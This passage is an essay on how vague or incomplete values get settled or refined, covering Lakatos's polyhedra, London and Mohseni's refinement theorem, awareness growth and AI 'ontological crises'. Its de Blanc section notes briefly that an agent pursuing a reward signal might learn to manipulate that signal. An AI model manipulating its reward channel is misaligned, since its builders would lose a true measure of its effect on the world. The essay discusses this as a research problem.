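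Shapiro quotes Simon Blackburn's example of the word "mother", which may seem clear until technology allows one woman to produce the ovum, another to carry the child and a third to bring it up. Blackburn considers it fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because the word was never suited to settling that question.

A want expressed in such a word may still settle a case that the word leaves open. Suppose a man living long before this technology wanted his savings to go to the mother of his first great-grandchild, and three women turn out to be candidates. If he wanted to reward whoever gave up her time to raise the child, then he wanted the money to go to the woman who did that. If he had no such purpose, or had several that favour different women, then neither his want nor the word "mother" settles who should get the money.

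Waismann thought that mathematical terms have no open texture. In *vagueness in mathematics?* (2017), Shapiro grants that it is hard to imagine a borderline case of an even natural number. Nobody could have disputed Anna's bet on a digit of pi by questioning the word "even". But Shapiro argues that other mathematical concepts were open for a long time, and his main example is the polyhedron.

### Is a hollow cube a polyhedron?

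Cubes and pyramids are polyhedra, roughly solids with flat polygons for faces. According to a formula attributed to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V is the number of corners (vertices), E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), Imre Lakatos reconstructed the history of this formula as a classroom dialogue. The teacher begins with a proof. The teacher imagines that the polyhedron's surface is thin rubber, removes one face and stretches the rest flat. This lowers F by 1, so V − E + F should now be 1. Next, the teacher draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The teacher then removes the triangles one by one, working inward from the outside. Each removal takes away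 either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, and neither changes the total. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the missing face brings the total to 2.

The students then produce awkward figures, such as a cube with a smaller cubical hollow sealed inside it. The hollow adds another 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, so all the counts double and the result is 4. The table gives the counts for this cube and two of their other figures.

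| Figure | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubical hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Cube with a cubical dent in one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Each figure makes a step of the proof fail. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, which can't be stretched flat as a single sheet after one face is removed from the outer surface. On the dented cube, the face around the dent is a ring. The first line drawn across the ring adds an edge without adding a face, so the total changes.

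The students agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what it proves. Some call the figures "monsters" and deny that they are real polyhedra, which saves the formula. Some restrict the theorem to simple convex polyhedra, for which the proof works, although the formula also holds for some other polyhedra. Some accept that the formula is false and lose interest in a concept that has become so untidy. Others also accept this but look for a more general theorem that covers all the figures.

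Whether the formula was false from the start depends on whether the hollow cube was already a polyhedron. Shapiro argues that this was undecided in earlier usage. Euclid defined a solid as something with length, breadth and depth, but he made no mathematical use of the definition. Mathematicians knew that a polyhedron needed flat polygonal faces, but had never said what else, if anything, it needed. They worked from familiar examples and still proved a good deal about them.

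The familiar examples all had a single surface and flat faces, and nobody had needed to say which of these features mattered. A defender of the formula could therefore reply that a single surface had always been part of the concept, while an opponent could reply that flat faces had always been enough. Kripke's sceptic exploits a similar freedom in interpreting past examples, but he has to invent a bizarre operation to do it, whereas here mathematicians seriously defended both answers.

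Calculation can settle a disagreement about a digit of pi, but not the one in Lakatos's classroom, where the two sides could agree on every count in the table and still disagree about what the word meant. Shapiro concludes that mathematicians had to make a decision, and he notes that restricting the theorem and generalising it both proved fruitful. Fruitfulness is a good reason to adopt a definition but weak evidence that people had meant it all along.

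The way people already use a term can also support conflicting answers. Shapiro's example is the idea of two collections being the same size. One old principle is that a whole is larger than any of its parts. Another is that two collections are the same size if and only if their members can be paired off with none left over. The two principles agree for finite collections. But every whole number n can be paired with the even number 2n, so there are as many even numbers as whole numbers by the second principle, and fewer by the first.

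Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle, and modern mathematicians follow him. Paolo Mancosu has since shown that a consistent, though less elegant, theory can keep the other principle instead.

Something similar may have happened to Anna. She may always have cared both that people are happy and that they run their own lives, and may have imagined only worlds that did well on both counts or badly on both. In the hidden manager's world, people are happy but don't run their own lives. If neither concern had priority, she had reason both to welcome his world and to reject it, and her values didn't settle which she should do.

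### One resolution, several or none

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a preference ranking: those with one resolution, several or none. The wants of Anna, Adam and the others illustrate all three. A detail is settled when its gap has only one resolution. Anna's ranking of the ten club members has such a gap, and the digit supplies the resolution. Adam's hope has one too if Burge is right, although it may take a chemist to complete it. So does Trina's wish for a tree, because her reason for wanting one already implied her verdict on the bonsai.

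The great-grandfather's want could be resolved in several ways if he had no purpose that gave him a reason to pick one of the three women over the others. A mathematician of Euclid's time who wanted a complete catalogue of polyhedra would have had no settled preference about including the hollow cube. A conflict between two concerns with no fixed priority can also be resolved in several ways, as long as the person could come to rank one above the other.

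The encyclopedia's examples of gaps with no resolution include a choice between the death of a friend and the deaths of two acquaintances. Anna might have such a gap between a happy world without music and a happy world in which only one language survives. If she were indifferent, a slight improvement to either world would make her prefer that world, but with a gap she might still be unable to choose.

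All three kinds of gap can feel the same to Anna, since in each case she would say that she doesn't know. The best evidence comes from presenting the question to her in different ways. If she rejects the managed world whoever describes it and whichever alternatives she hears about first, her preference probably had one resolution, although the descriptions might all share a slant that she hasn't noticed. If her answer changes with the presentation, and she can find no mistake in any version, her preference probably had several resolutions. If she understands every version and still cannot rank the managed world against the present one, it may have none.

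## What does an agent gain by examining its options in finer detail?

Anna may never find out whether her wish for a happy world already ruled out the hidden manager, but she still has to decide how long to think before she votes or gives money. Thinking takes time, and it may spoil her enthusiasm for something she was glad to support. Decision theorists have a well-known argument for gathering facts before a choice, and London and Mohseni make a parallel one for examining values.

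### Why free information helps

The argument about facts is I. J. Good's theorem, which Hacking used to explain why people should bother to reason. Good published it in 1967, about forty years after Frank Ramsey proved a special case. It holds because a person who looks at the evidence first can still choose whatever she would have chosen without looking, and will switch only if the evidence makes another option look better.

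The theorem applies only if the information is free and concerns facts whose probabilities don't depend on what she chooses. She must also expect to follow through on her plans once she has learned the information, and her probabilities must meet some technical requirements.

Other people's reactions can also make information harmful, as Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971. Suppose two farmers know that exactly one of their crops will fail, and each would rather have half a harvest for certain than an even chance of a whole one. They agree to share. If a free forecast had revealed whose crop would fail before they agreed, the other farmer would have refused to share. Both farmers should therefore hope that any forecast comes after they agree, since an earlier one would leave each of them facing the gamble.

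Good's theorem takes the agent's values as given, so it applies to Anna's bet on a digit of pi but not to her question about the hidden manager.

### Options as averages

London and Mohseni work in a framework that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It treats acts, states of the world and outcomes all as propositions, such as "Anna gives money" or "everyone is happy", and the agent has a probability and a utility for each. Other decision theorists, such as Leonard Savage, keep the three separate. Bolker proved that suitable probabilities and utilities exist for anyone whose preferences between propositions meet certain conditions.

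The averaging rule that gave Anna's utility of 8.2 for universal happiness belongs to this framework. For an option A that can come about in exactly two ways, B1 and B2, it weights the utility of each version by how likely that version is if A happens:

U(A) = P(B1 given A) × U(A and B1) + P(B2 given A) × U(A and B2)

In this framework, any option Anna describes could be described more precisely, so every option is an average over finer versions of itself. London and Mohseni first imagine an ideal agent who has evaluated all these versions. They then consider a limited agent who has evaluated only some coarse options and has to decide whether to examine them in finer detail.

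### A theorem about examining values

In a binary refinement, the agent splits one option, A, into "A and B1" and "A and B2", using a distinction she had not considered before. She can repeat the step to divide the option further, so splitting it into five versions takes four binary refinements. London and Mohseni also treat discovering a wholly new option as splitting a catch-all option, "something I haven't thought of".

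Before she refines A, the agent doesn't know what she will think of its versions. She does have probabilities for the possible results, which consist of a utility for each version, u1 and u2, and a probability q that choosing A would bring about the first. London and Mohseni impose two conditions on these expectations. One is the refinement reflection principle:

U0(A) = E[q u1 + (1 − q) u2]

Here U0(A) is the utility Anna assigns to A now, and E is the average over all the ways her reflection might turn out. If she expects an option to look worse on average after reflection, the principle requires her to value it less now.

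The other condition is refinement uncertainty. She must give some positive probability to finding that the two versions differ in value.

London and Mohseni prove that if both conditions hold, refinement is free and A is the agent's best current option, then she expects to do strictly better by refining A before she chooses. The proof rests on a simple fact about averages. The larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of the two, and it is above that average whenever the numbers differ and both have some weight. Therefore

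E[the larger of u1 and u2] > E[q u1 + (1 − q) u2] = U0(A)

Suppose Anna can back a scheme to make her town happier, and she values the scheme at 10. The organisers will put either the residents or a professional manager in charge. If she leaves the decision to the organisers, each is equally likely. She has never asked herself which she would prefer. On reflection, she may find that one option is worth 16 and the other 4, or that one is worth 12 and the other 8. She thinks these two results are equally likely.

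| Result of reflection | Better design | Worse design | Leaving it to the organisers | Choosing the better design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference matters a lot | 16 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| The difference matters less | 12 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Average | 14 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

If Anna reflects and then chooses the design, she can expect 14 instead of 10, because she no longer has to accept a mixture of good and bad versions. If she leaves the design to the organisers, the scheme is worth 10 in both rows, so reflection alone doesn't raise her opinion of it.

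In this calculation, the present value of the scheme is what Anna would get without choosing between the designs. If she assumed that she would identify the better design and insist on it, she would already value the scheme at 14. That value would include the benefit of reflection, so adding the gain from the theorem would count the benefit twice.

It also matters that she examines her best option. Suppose she could instead support a parade worth 3, and knows that no version of it would be worth more than 5. Examining the parade in detail would not change what she does.

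### Finding something to dislike

Often Anna cannot choose between the versions. Suppose the organisers offer her the scheme as it stands, and her only alternative is a library fund worth 9. She values the scheme at 10, but expects closer examination to show that it is worth either 16 or 4, with equal probability.

If she backs the scheme without looking, she gets 10 on average. If she looks first, she will back the scheme when it is worth 16 and switch to the library, which is worth 9, when the scheme is worth 4. Looking first is therefore worth (16 + 9)/2 = 12.5 on average.

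The whole gain of 2.5 comes from the possibility that she finds a feature she dislikes. That discovery would lower her opinion of the scheme, but it would lead her to abandon the scheme and get 9 instead of 4, a gain of 5. If she likes what she finds, she backs the scheme, as she would have done anyway.

She gains from examining the scheme only if what she learns could lead her to switch to a better option. If the library fund were worth 3, she would back the scheme even if it turned out to be worth 4, so examining it would not help her. Nor would it help if she had already signed a binding agreement to support the scheme.

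This case falls outside London and Mohseni's theorem, which assumes that the agent can choose either version. The reasoning behind Good's theorem still applies, although she learns about her values rather than the world. But uncertainty alone about the scheme's value no longer guarantees a gain. There must also be some chance that what she learns will reverse her choice.

### When to stop

Reflection usually means giving something up. Anna should give up no more than 4 to examine the scheme if she can choose its design, and no more than 2.5 if she can only accept or reject it as it stands.

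London and Mohseni also consider a series of refinements that each cost the same amount, c. They assume vanishing returns, meaning that each refinement has a smaller expected gain than the last and the gains shrink towards zero. The best policy is then to continue as long as the next refinement is expected to gain at least c. If the expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and so on, and each refinement costs 1.5, Anna should stop after two, because the third would gain only 1. Her expected net gain is (4 − 1.5) + (2 − 1.5) = 3.

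The argument depends heavily on the assumption of vanishing returns. Suppose the first refinement has an expected gain of only 1 but makes possible a second with an expected gain of 5, and each takes effort worth 2. An agent who looks only one step ahead will stop at once, although the two refinements together would gain 6 for effort worth 4. Anna may be in this position, since she might have to work through many dull questions about who would administer a happy world before she reaches the question of whether anyone should manage it at all.

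*Unawareness as a computational constraint*, a forum post, suggests a different rule. If larger considerations tend to come to mind before smaller ones, a thinker can estimate the chance that something she has not yet considered would reverse her verdict, and stop when that chance is low enough. This rule also depends on the order in which considerations arrive. It is less sensitive to the stakes, since a 1 per cent chance of reversal may matter little when choosing a restaurant but a great deal when choosing a form of government.

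### Conflicting values and conflicting people

So far Anna has given each option a single number. But someone who values both honesty and kindness may not know how much of one to give up for the other. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of choice for such people, and London and Mohseni apply their model to it.

Suppose Anna's friend has written a bad novel. She scores "tell him" at 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and "say nothing" at 2 for honesty and 6 for kindness. Then she notices two ways of telling him. Doing it at a party scores 7 for honesty and −1 for kindness, while doing it in private, with suggestions, scores 9 and 7. The private talk beats saying nothing on both counts, so she can choose it without deciding how to weigh honesty against kindness.

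London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of resolving a dilemma in this way if the agent hasn't ruled out that result. This condition is close to the conclusion, because if Anna thinks that some version of one option might be better on both counts, her own beliefs imply a chance of finding one. The proof doesn't establish how often real dilemmas are resolved this way, and Anna still has to weigh the two values if no version is best on both counts.

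Refinement can also help people in conflict. The arborist and the baker both wanted the whole orange until they noticed that the arborist cared about its seeds and the baker about its rind. Suppose the seeds account for 80 per cent of the orange's value to the arborist and the rind for 20 per cent, that these proportions are reversed for the baker, and that the value of each part is proportional to the amount received. If they split both parts evenly, each gets half of the orange's value to them. If the arborist takes all the seeds and the baker all the rind, each gets 80 per cent. If the arborist had cared only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, this division would have given each of them everything they wanted, twice as much as an even split. If they had both valued the parts in the same proportions, distinguishing seeds from rind would have gained them nothing.

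London and Mohseni generalise the story using John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, which selects the agreement with the highest product of the two parties' gains over what they would have without an agreement. They argue that, before the parties know how their interests differ, each can expect a better bargain from refining.

The proof relies on a claim that neither party's payoff falls when more agreements become possible, but the Nash solution does not guarantee this. Suppose the best agreement gives each party 0.75, for a product of about 0.56, and a new one would give the first party 1 and the second 0.7, for a product of 0.7. The solution moves to the new agreement, and the second party loses 0.05. The gains in the orange story are real, but the general result needs a further argument.

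London and Mohseni reach a similar result for games in which each player's gain starts out as the other's loss. When one player splits a move into two versions, both players may find that they prefer the same version. They will then avoid the other, so the best equilibrium has a positive total payoff on average. This cannot happen in chess or poker, where the rules make one side win whatever the other loses. The result also assumes that the players share the same beliefs about how the refinement might turn out.

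### New possibilities and old beliefs

When Anna refines an option, she also has to decide how likely the new versions are. The usual Bayesian rule for learning from evidence covers cases in which she rules out possibilities already on her list, but not cases in which the list gets longer.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism for agents who discover new possibilities. The agent keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities, provided that those exclude each other. Richard Bradley defended a version of the rule in a 2017 book, arguing that discovering that one's categories were too coarse is not in itself a reason to change one's attitude to them.

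*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) sets out an example in which someone is thinking about tomorrow's weather. If she gives cold, cloudy weather a probability of 20 per cent and then realises that it could be either humid or not, she should divide the 20 per cent between those two possibilities. Suppose she also gives cold rain 40 per cent and cold snow 10 per cent, and then realises that there might be mist instead. She has to take some probability from the old possibilities, but cold rain should remain four times as likely as cold snow. If she gives mist 20 per cent, cold rain falls to 32 per cent and cold snow to 8 per cent.

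The rule doesn't determine how much probability the mist should get. Karni and Vierø's model has a similar gap, because the old ratios don't fully determine the new probabilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) propose a further assumption to narrow them down.

A more serious problem is that a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* gives the example of a man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He now finds an affair less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than he did before, and this change is not irrational.

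The same thing can happen when someone only draws a finer distinction. Steele and Stefánsson describe a filmgoer who knows the film will be either a thriller or a comedy, in either French or German. She then realises the difficulty of the language matters too. She expects the cinema's owner to choose films in simple language and associates simple language with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller.

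Steele and Stefánsson therefore keep the rule only for pairs of old possibilities whose comparison the new one doesn't affect. But Mahtani shows with an example that their test for this can fail. Suppose you are about to see a fair ten pence coin tossed, and you think its tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion 50 per cent each. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on tails instead. Stonehenge excludes both heads and the lion, so under the test it is irrelevant to how they compare, and by the rule they must stay equally likely. If you give Stonehenge 10 per cent, heads and the lion must each fall to 45. But you know the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 50 and only the lion should fall, to 40.

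Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that we need a theory of how an agent's set of possibilities changes before we can formulate a rule, such as reverse Bayesianism, for spreading her confidence over the new set.

Another dispute concerns which possibilities belong in the set. Steele and Stefánsson proposed limiting it to those the agent is aware of. De Canson objects in *On Algebra Relativisation* that an agent has to be certain that one of the possibilities in the set is true. Someone who could name only comedies and thrillers would then have to be certain that any film was one or the other, and should be willing to bet her life on it. But she may well suspect that there are genres she has never heard of.

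De Canson would give the agent a catch-all possibility for whatever she cannot name but doesn't consider impossible. When she learns about a new genre, she splits the catch-all. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesian theory can then treat all awareness growth as refinement. Steele and Stefánsson had objected that people cannot have a degree of confidence in something they cannot articulate. De Canson replies that many scientists think nobody has yet formulated the correct theory of what they study. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson themselves allow a catch-all for agents who suspect that they have left something out.

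Anna could use a catch-all for versions of a happy world that she has not imagined. London and Mohseni do not require her to keep the old ratios between her probabilities when she splits it. She may even change how likely she thinks the original option is, as long as she doesn't expect the change to go in one direction more than the other.

### Expecting to see things differently

Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar constraint, which they call awareness reflection. If an agent expects to become more aware, and nothing else about her will change, her present confidence in a claim should equal the average of the confidence levels she expects to have later.

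Awareness reflection is weaker than reverse Bayesianism. Suppose Anna assigns a probability of 40 per cent to sun, 40 per cent to cloud and 20 per cent to some other weather that she cannot specify. She expects that once she has specified it, she will assign 60 per cent to sun and 20 per cent to cloud, or the reverse, with equal probability. The average of her possible future probabilities is still 40 per cent for each, so she satisfies awareness reflection. But she is certain that she will stop regarding sun and cloud as equally likely, which reverse Bayesianism forbids.

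The argument for awareness reflection is about betting. Suppose Anna is 60 per cent confident of sun but expects her confidence to average 40 per cent once she is more aware. She will pay 60 today for a ticket that pays 100 if it is sunny, and she expects to sell it later for 40. By offering her further bets, each of which she would accept at the time, a bookmaker can turn this expected loss into a certain one.

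Anna can predict the effect of ideas she has not had yet by looking at how her past opinions changed. If half the schemes she has supported looked worse once she knew more about them, she can expect about an even chance that the next one will too.

Steele and Stefánsson apply the same idea to preferences. An agent should not predict that greater awareness alone will reverse her ranking of two options. Anna can give even odds to a reversal in her choice between the scheme and the library without violating this principle, because the prediction they have in mind is about averages. On average, she expects to value the scheme at 10 and the library at 9, which is how she values them now.

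Someone who violated the principle would pay to stop her later, more aware self from choosing. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that paying to limit one's options can be reasonable. For example, a father of small children might have a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, to guard against a later temptation to have another child. They reply that he remembers the relevant facts more vividly now than he will later. But someone who stops her more aware self from choosing is paying to act on less information.

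The closest counterpart to London and Mohseni's principle in Steele and Stefánsson's *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022) concerns how much an agent values an outcome. If she supposes that greater awareness would lead her to value an outcome at 16, then under that supposition she should value it at 16 now. For her current value to equal the average of the values she might come to have, she must also be sure that only her awareness will grow, expect no change in her probabilities for the relevant events, and not care which values she ends up with. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the principle may rarely apply.

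### What the theorem takes for granted

Each of the main assumptions behind London and Mohseni's result can fail, with different consequences for Anna.

An agent who refuses to examine her options because she expects to be disappointed usually has reason to think her current valuation is too high. Suppose she values the scheme at 10, but expects its two designs to turn out to be worth either 9 and 3 or 7 and 5, with equal probability. The better design is then worth 8 on average, which is less than 10. But both pairs average 6, so if she trusts these expectations, she should value the scheme as it stands at 6, and reflection gains her 2. The refinement reflection principle assumes that she has already made this correction.

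An agent can lose, however, by waiting for a later valuation that lacks authority. Suppose again that Anna has to take the scheme or leave it, with the library worth 9 as her alternative. Before deciding, she will hear one of two equally likely speakers. A charming one would lead her to value the scheme at 16, and a gloomy one would lead her to value it at 4. By her present and better judgement, it is worth 10 whoever speaks. Her expected valuation is still 10, so the formula for the reflection principle holds. But after hearing the gloomy speaker, she would give up the scheme, worth 10, for the library, worth 9. Listening first is therefore worth (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 she would get by taking the scheme without listening.

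She doesn't have to trust her later verdict completely. Let t be the probability that the verdict is right, and assume that she will act on it either way. Looking first is then worth 12.5t + 9.5(1 − t), or 9.5 + 3t, which is more than 10 if t is above one sixth. This little trust is enough because she loses only 1 by acting on a false warning and gains 5 by acting on a correct one. If the library were worth much less than the scheme, she would lose more by acting on a false warning and would need to trust her later verdict more.

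Finally, London and Mohseni assume that refinement specifies commitments the agent already has. Suppose a month among the organisers makes Anna stop caring whether people run their own lives. She now values a managed scheme at 16 and backs it, although by her earlier values it was worth 4 and the library was worth 9. While she has gained by her new values, she has lost by her old ones. The inequality in the proof can still hold, since it depends only on the numbers, but it gives her no reason to want to spend the month with them.

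The inequality doesn't depend on where the numbers came from. Looking first has the same expected value whether Anna's 16 and 4 describe what she valued all along or a verdict she formed on the spot. But the numbers before and after must be on the same scale, a requirement Steele and Stefánsson state explicitly. If she came to double all her scores, the scheme would go from 10 to 20 without any change in her preferences. Refinement also requires that the original description still apply to something, since otherwise there is nothing to split.

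London and Mohseni set aside what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, which can change how a person understands and evaluates the world. Paul argues that nobody can choose such an experience rationally in the usual way, because its value cannot be known beforehand. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the prospective parent's problem is a lack of awareness. For example, she may not know that there is a kind of tiredness in which people still function reasonably well. She can estimate how someone with her present beliefs and preferences but greater awareness would value parenthood, and choose by that estimate. But she cannot get the benefit of examining the details before she chooses, because she will see some of them only after she has had the child.

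## What happens when the terms of a value do not survive closer examination?

Whenever Anna refined an option, each refined version was still a version of the original. A scheme with a professional manager is still a scheme, and splitting an orange into seeds and rind is still a way of dividing it. Similarly, if psychologists told her that "happiness" covers two different states, contentment and excitement, she could ask how much she values each. But they might instead tell her that no such state as happiness exists, and that people call themselves happy because of a jumble of processes with nothing in common. That theory would replace her category instead of refining it, so she could not divide happiness into kinds and value each one.

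One way to tell whether reflection has refined a person's value or replaced it is to ask whether she can recover the old description from the new one. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a strict version of this test. It represents an ontology, the set of features someone uses to describe the world, as a rule that assigns a list of numbers to each possible course of events. A linear ontology translation must compute the old numbers correctly in every case as weighted sums of the new ones. If the old list records a day's rainfall and the new one records the rainfall before noon and after noon, the translation adds the two, and anyone who cared about the day's rainfall can still care about it. But if two situations differ in the old description and not in the new one, no translation can recover the difference.

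In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal is stated in terms that its improved picture of the world no longer contains. He imagines a machine that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If its builders give it a quantum model that doesn't refer to atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means before it can make plans.

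### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent could avoid the crisis by having a goal about its inputs. Such a goal always makes sense, because the agent goes on receiving the same kinds of input whatever it comes to believe about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, for example, tries to maximise a number that arrives through a reward channel. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which studies agents who revise their beliefs about what causes what, treats utility as one of the variables in the agent's model. It similarly suggests that she can always observe her utility, even when she is wrong about what her actions will lead to, though the paper's results don't depend on this.

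De Blanc finds goals about inputs unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is a stand-in for that, and the agent might learn to manipulate it. Anna has a similar reason to reject such a goal, since reports that everyone is happy would not give her what she wants.

He proposes translating the goal instead. The agent has an old model and a new one, each with a finite number of states. In both, the agent's actions change the state with certain probabilities, and the state determines how likely each observation is. The utility function U covers only the old states. De Blanc looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state s is then

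U′(s) = the sum, over all old states r, of φ(r given s) × U(r)

The agent therefore values a new state as it would value a gamble over the old states that resemble it.

De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are nearly identical, φ should match their states nearly one to one. He adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and chooses the two maps so that each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. To test a pair of maps, the agent translates a new state into old ones, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match.

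He measures each mismatch by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. The best maps have the smallest total mismatch. (The formula he prints for the observations has an extra factor that makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible, but his prose makes the intention clear.)

In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations.

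De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best result of ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, where the old locations are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

| New location | Old location | Value if only the right end counts | Value if every step right counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
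| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The ends match because the agent can see them. The new middle location is two steps from both ends, and no old location was. Old location 2 was two steps from the right end but only one from the left, and old location 3 was the reverse. Each matches the new location's distance from only one end, so the map gives them probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

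De Blanc's method keeps the agent's goal at the right end, as most people would expect, because the right ends of the old and new corridors look the same to the agent and respond to its actions in the same way. De Blanc also mentions a less plausible answer, that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it thought. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place. In the new one they are different, and the agent may never have had a reason to say which it wanted.

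De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and acknowledges that it applies only to models with finitely many states and needs too much computation for large ones. Some runs got stuck on maps that no small change could improve. The method also doesn't cover agents whose sensors or limbs change, or models that divide time differently. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values, which might help people build machines that serve those values.

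The method also has trouble with states that differ only in value. Suppose Anna's old model contained two happy worlds, one managed and one unmanaged, that behaved alike and looked alike to her, but she valued one at 10 and the other at −8. Swapping them would leave all her predictions unchanged, so de Blanc's test would give no reason to translate a new state into one rather than the other.

### Steps on a staircase

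Colthurst (2013) doubts that the agent needs to search for a map, because evidence that overturns a model usually shows how the new model relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, put a limit on velocities and gave a rule for combining them.

Colthurst mainly objects to the resulting utility function. Suppose a robot believes a line has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and values each at its number. It then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99, ten for each old one. The map assigns new positions 30 to 39 to old position 3, so all ten are worth 3, and the value jumps to 4 at position 40. A robot that wants to reach the far end would see no benefit in walking from 30 to 39. Colthurst thinks it would want its utility to rise smoothly, for example by a tenth with each position.

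The robot's discovery is a pure refinement, and in such cases the composed utility function gives every version the same value as the original. By this method, the arborist and the baker would have to give the same rating to both ways of dividing their orange, and would gain nothing from distinguishing the two divisions.

Colthurst suggests considering every utility function on the new positions whose average over each group of ten equals the old value. One such function is one-tenth of the position number, minus 0.45. The numbers from 30 to 39 average 34.5, so the function averages 3 over that group, which matches the old value. Countless other functions also qualify, so the robot needs preferences between utility functions. Colthurst calls these meta-preferences and suggests that they might favour smooth, symmetrical and simple functions. He admits that naming them doesn't explain how to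 construct them. If a robot is cautious about risking one resource and then discovers another, its old goal doesn't determine whether it should be cautious about the new one.

A reader replied that de Blanc's map is probabilistic and so need not produce a staircase. This seems partly right, since the value in the last column of the table rises with every step. But the steps are worth 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the agent had valued them equally.

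### Keeping the value when the theory changes

Colthurst jokes that evolution gave him a taste for sugar and a fear of spiders, but no adequate way to restate them in terms of a quantum wave function. Still, people who learn physics rarely stop liking sugar. *Rescuing the utility function*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that people are right to carry on as before. When something they value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default feel the same way about what it consists of.

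Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that people value warmth in the world around them for its own sake. Scientists then show that heat is the disordered motion of particles. People might despair because physics contains no basic ingredient called heat, or they might conclude that warm water is as warm as it ever was and that they now know what its warmth consists of. Yudkowsky recommends the second response, which he calls rescuing the utility function. He notes that "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like a report of a discovery but includes a requirement that only basic ingredients of the universe count as valuable. The discovery doesn't support that requirement.

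In one of Yudkowsky's real examples, which could be Anna's, someone might ask what the point of happiness is if it is only neurons firing. By his rule, Anna should go on wanting people to be happy and accept that happiness involves neurons.

Yudkowsky does not claim that logic requires people to rescue their values. Someone who has lost all interest in warmth is consistent, and so is someone who values it as particle motion. Only the confused person in between has to choose, and consistency gives her no reason to prefer either option. Yudkowsky appeals instead to her existing feelings, which make it unattractive to end up valuing nothing. One might object that it is circular to argue that people "should" rescue their values when the idea of "should" may itself need rescuing. Yudkowsky accepts the circularity but calls the result self-consistent. This is a modest defence, because by his own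 account giving up on warmth would be self-consistent too.

The rule is also harder to apply when the old category doesn't match anything neatly. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of fireplaces as one thing, they would have to decide whether both still count. If they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good, looking for the nearest thing to caloric might lead them to electricity. Yudkowsky would have them go back to the feeling they had before they adopted the false theory and attach it to particle motion. He recommends something similar to people who believed that goodness is whatever God commands and then lose their faith. They can start again from the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory, and need not look for a substitute commander.

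He is less sure how far back to go when a moral theory didn't depend on a factual mistake. His example is Alice, who believes in private property and then becomes troubled by the thought that property consists of atoms, some of which she exchanges with the atmosphere at every breath. She could apply her theory to atoms and not worry about the exchange, or go back to her feelings about ownership and reward and build a new theory.

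When the terms of a value do not survive closer examination, there are reasons both to keep the value and to discard it. People are bad at constructing moral theories, so keeping every such value might preserve a great deal of nonsense and cruelty. But babies aren't born believing that all thinking beings have rights, and Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to inspire the movement against slavery. Someone who discarded every conclusion with a doubtful origin might also lose the belief in those rights. Yudkowsky leaves open where to draw the line.

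### Walking off the edge of the map

The rescue works best when the new picture contains an obvious successor to the old category. Armstrong (2020), in *Go west, young man!*, describes a case with too many possible successors. A dying parent gives a child an old map and a compass and says to go west. The goal seems clear at first, but the map is incomplete, and west on a compass differs slightly from west on a standard map. To the parent, going west also meant adventure and the chance of riches, and neither of them has realised that the world is round.

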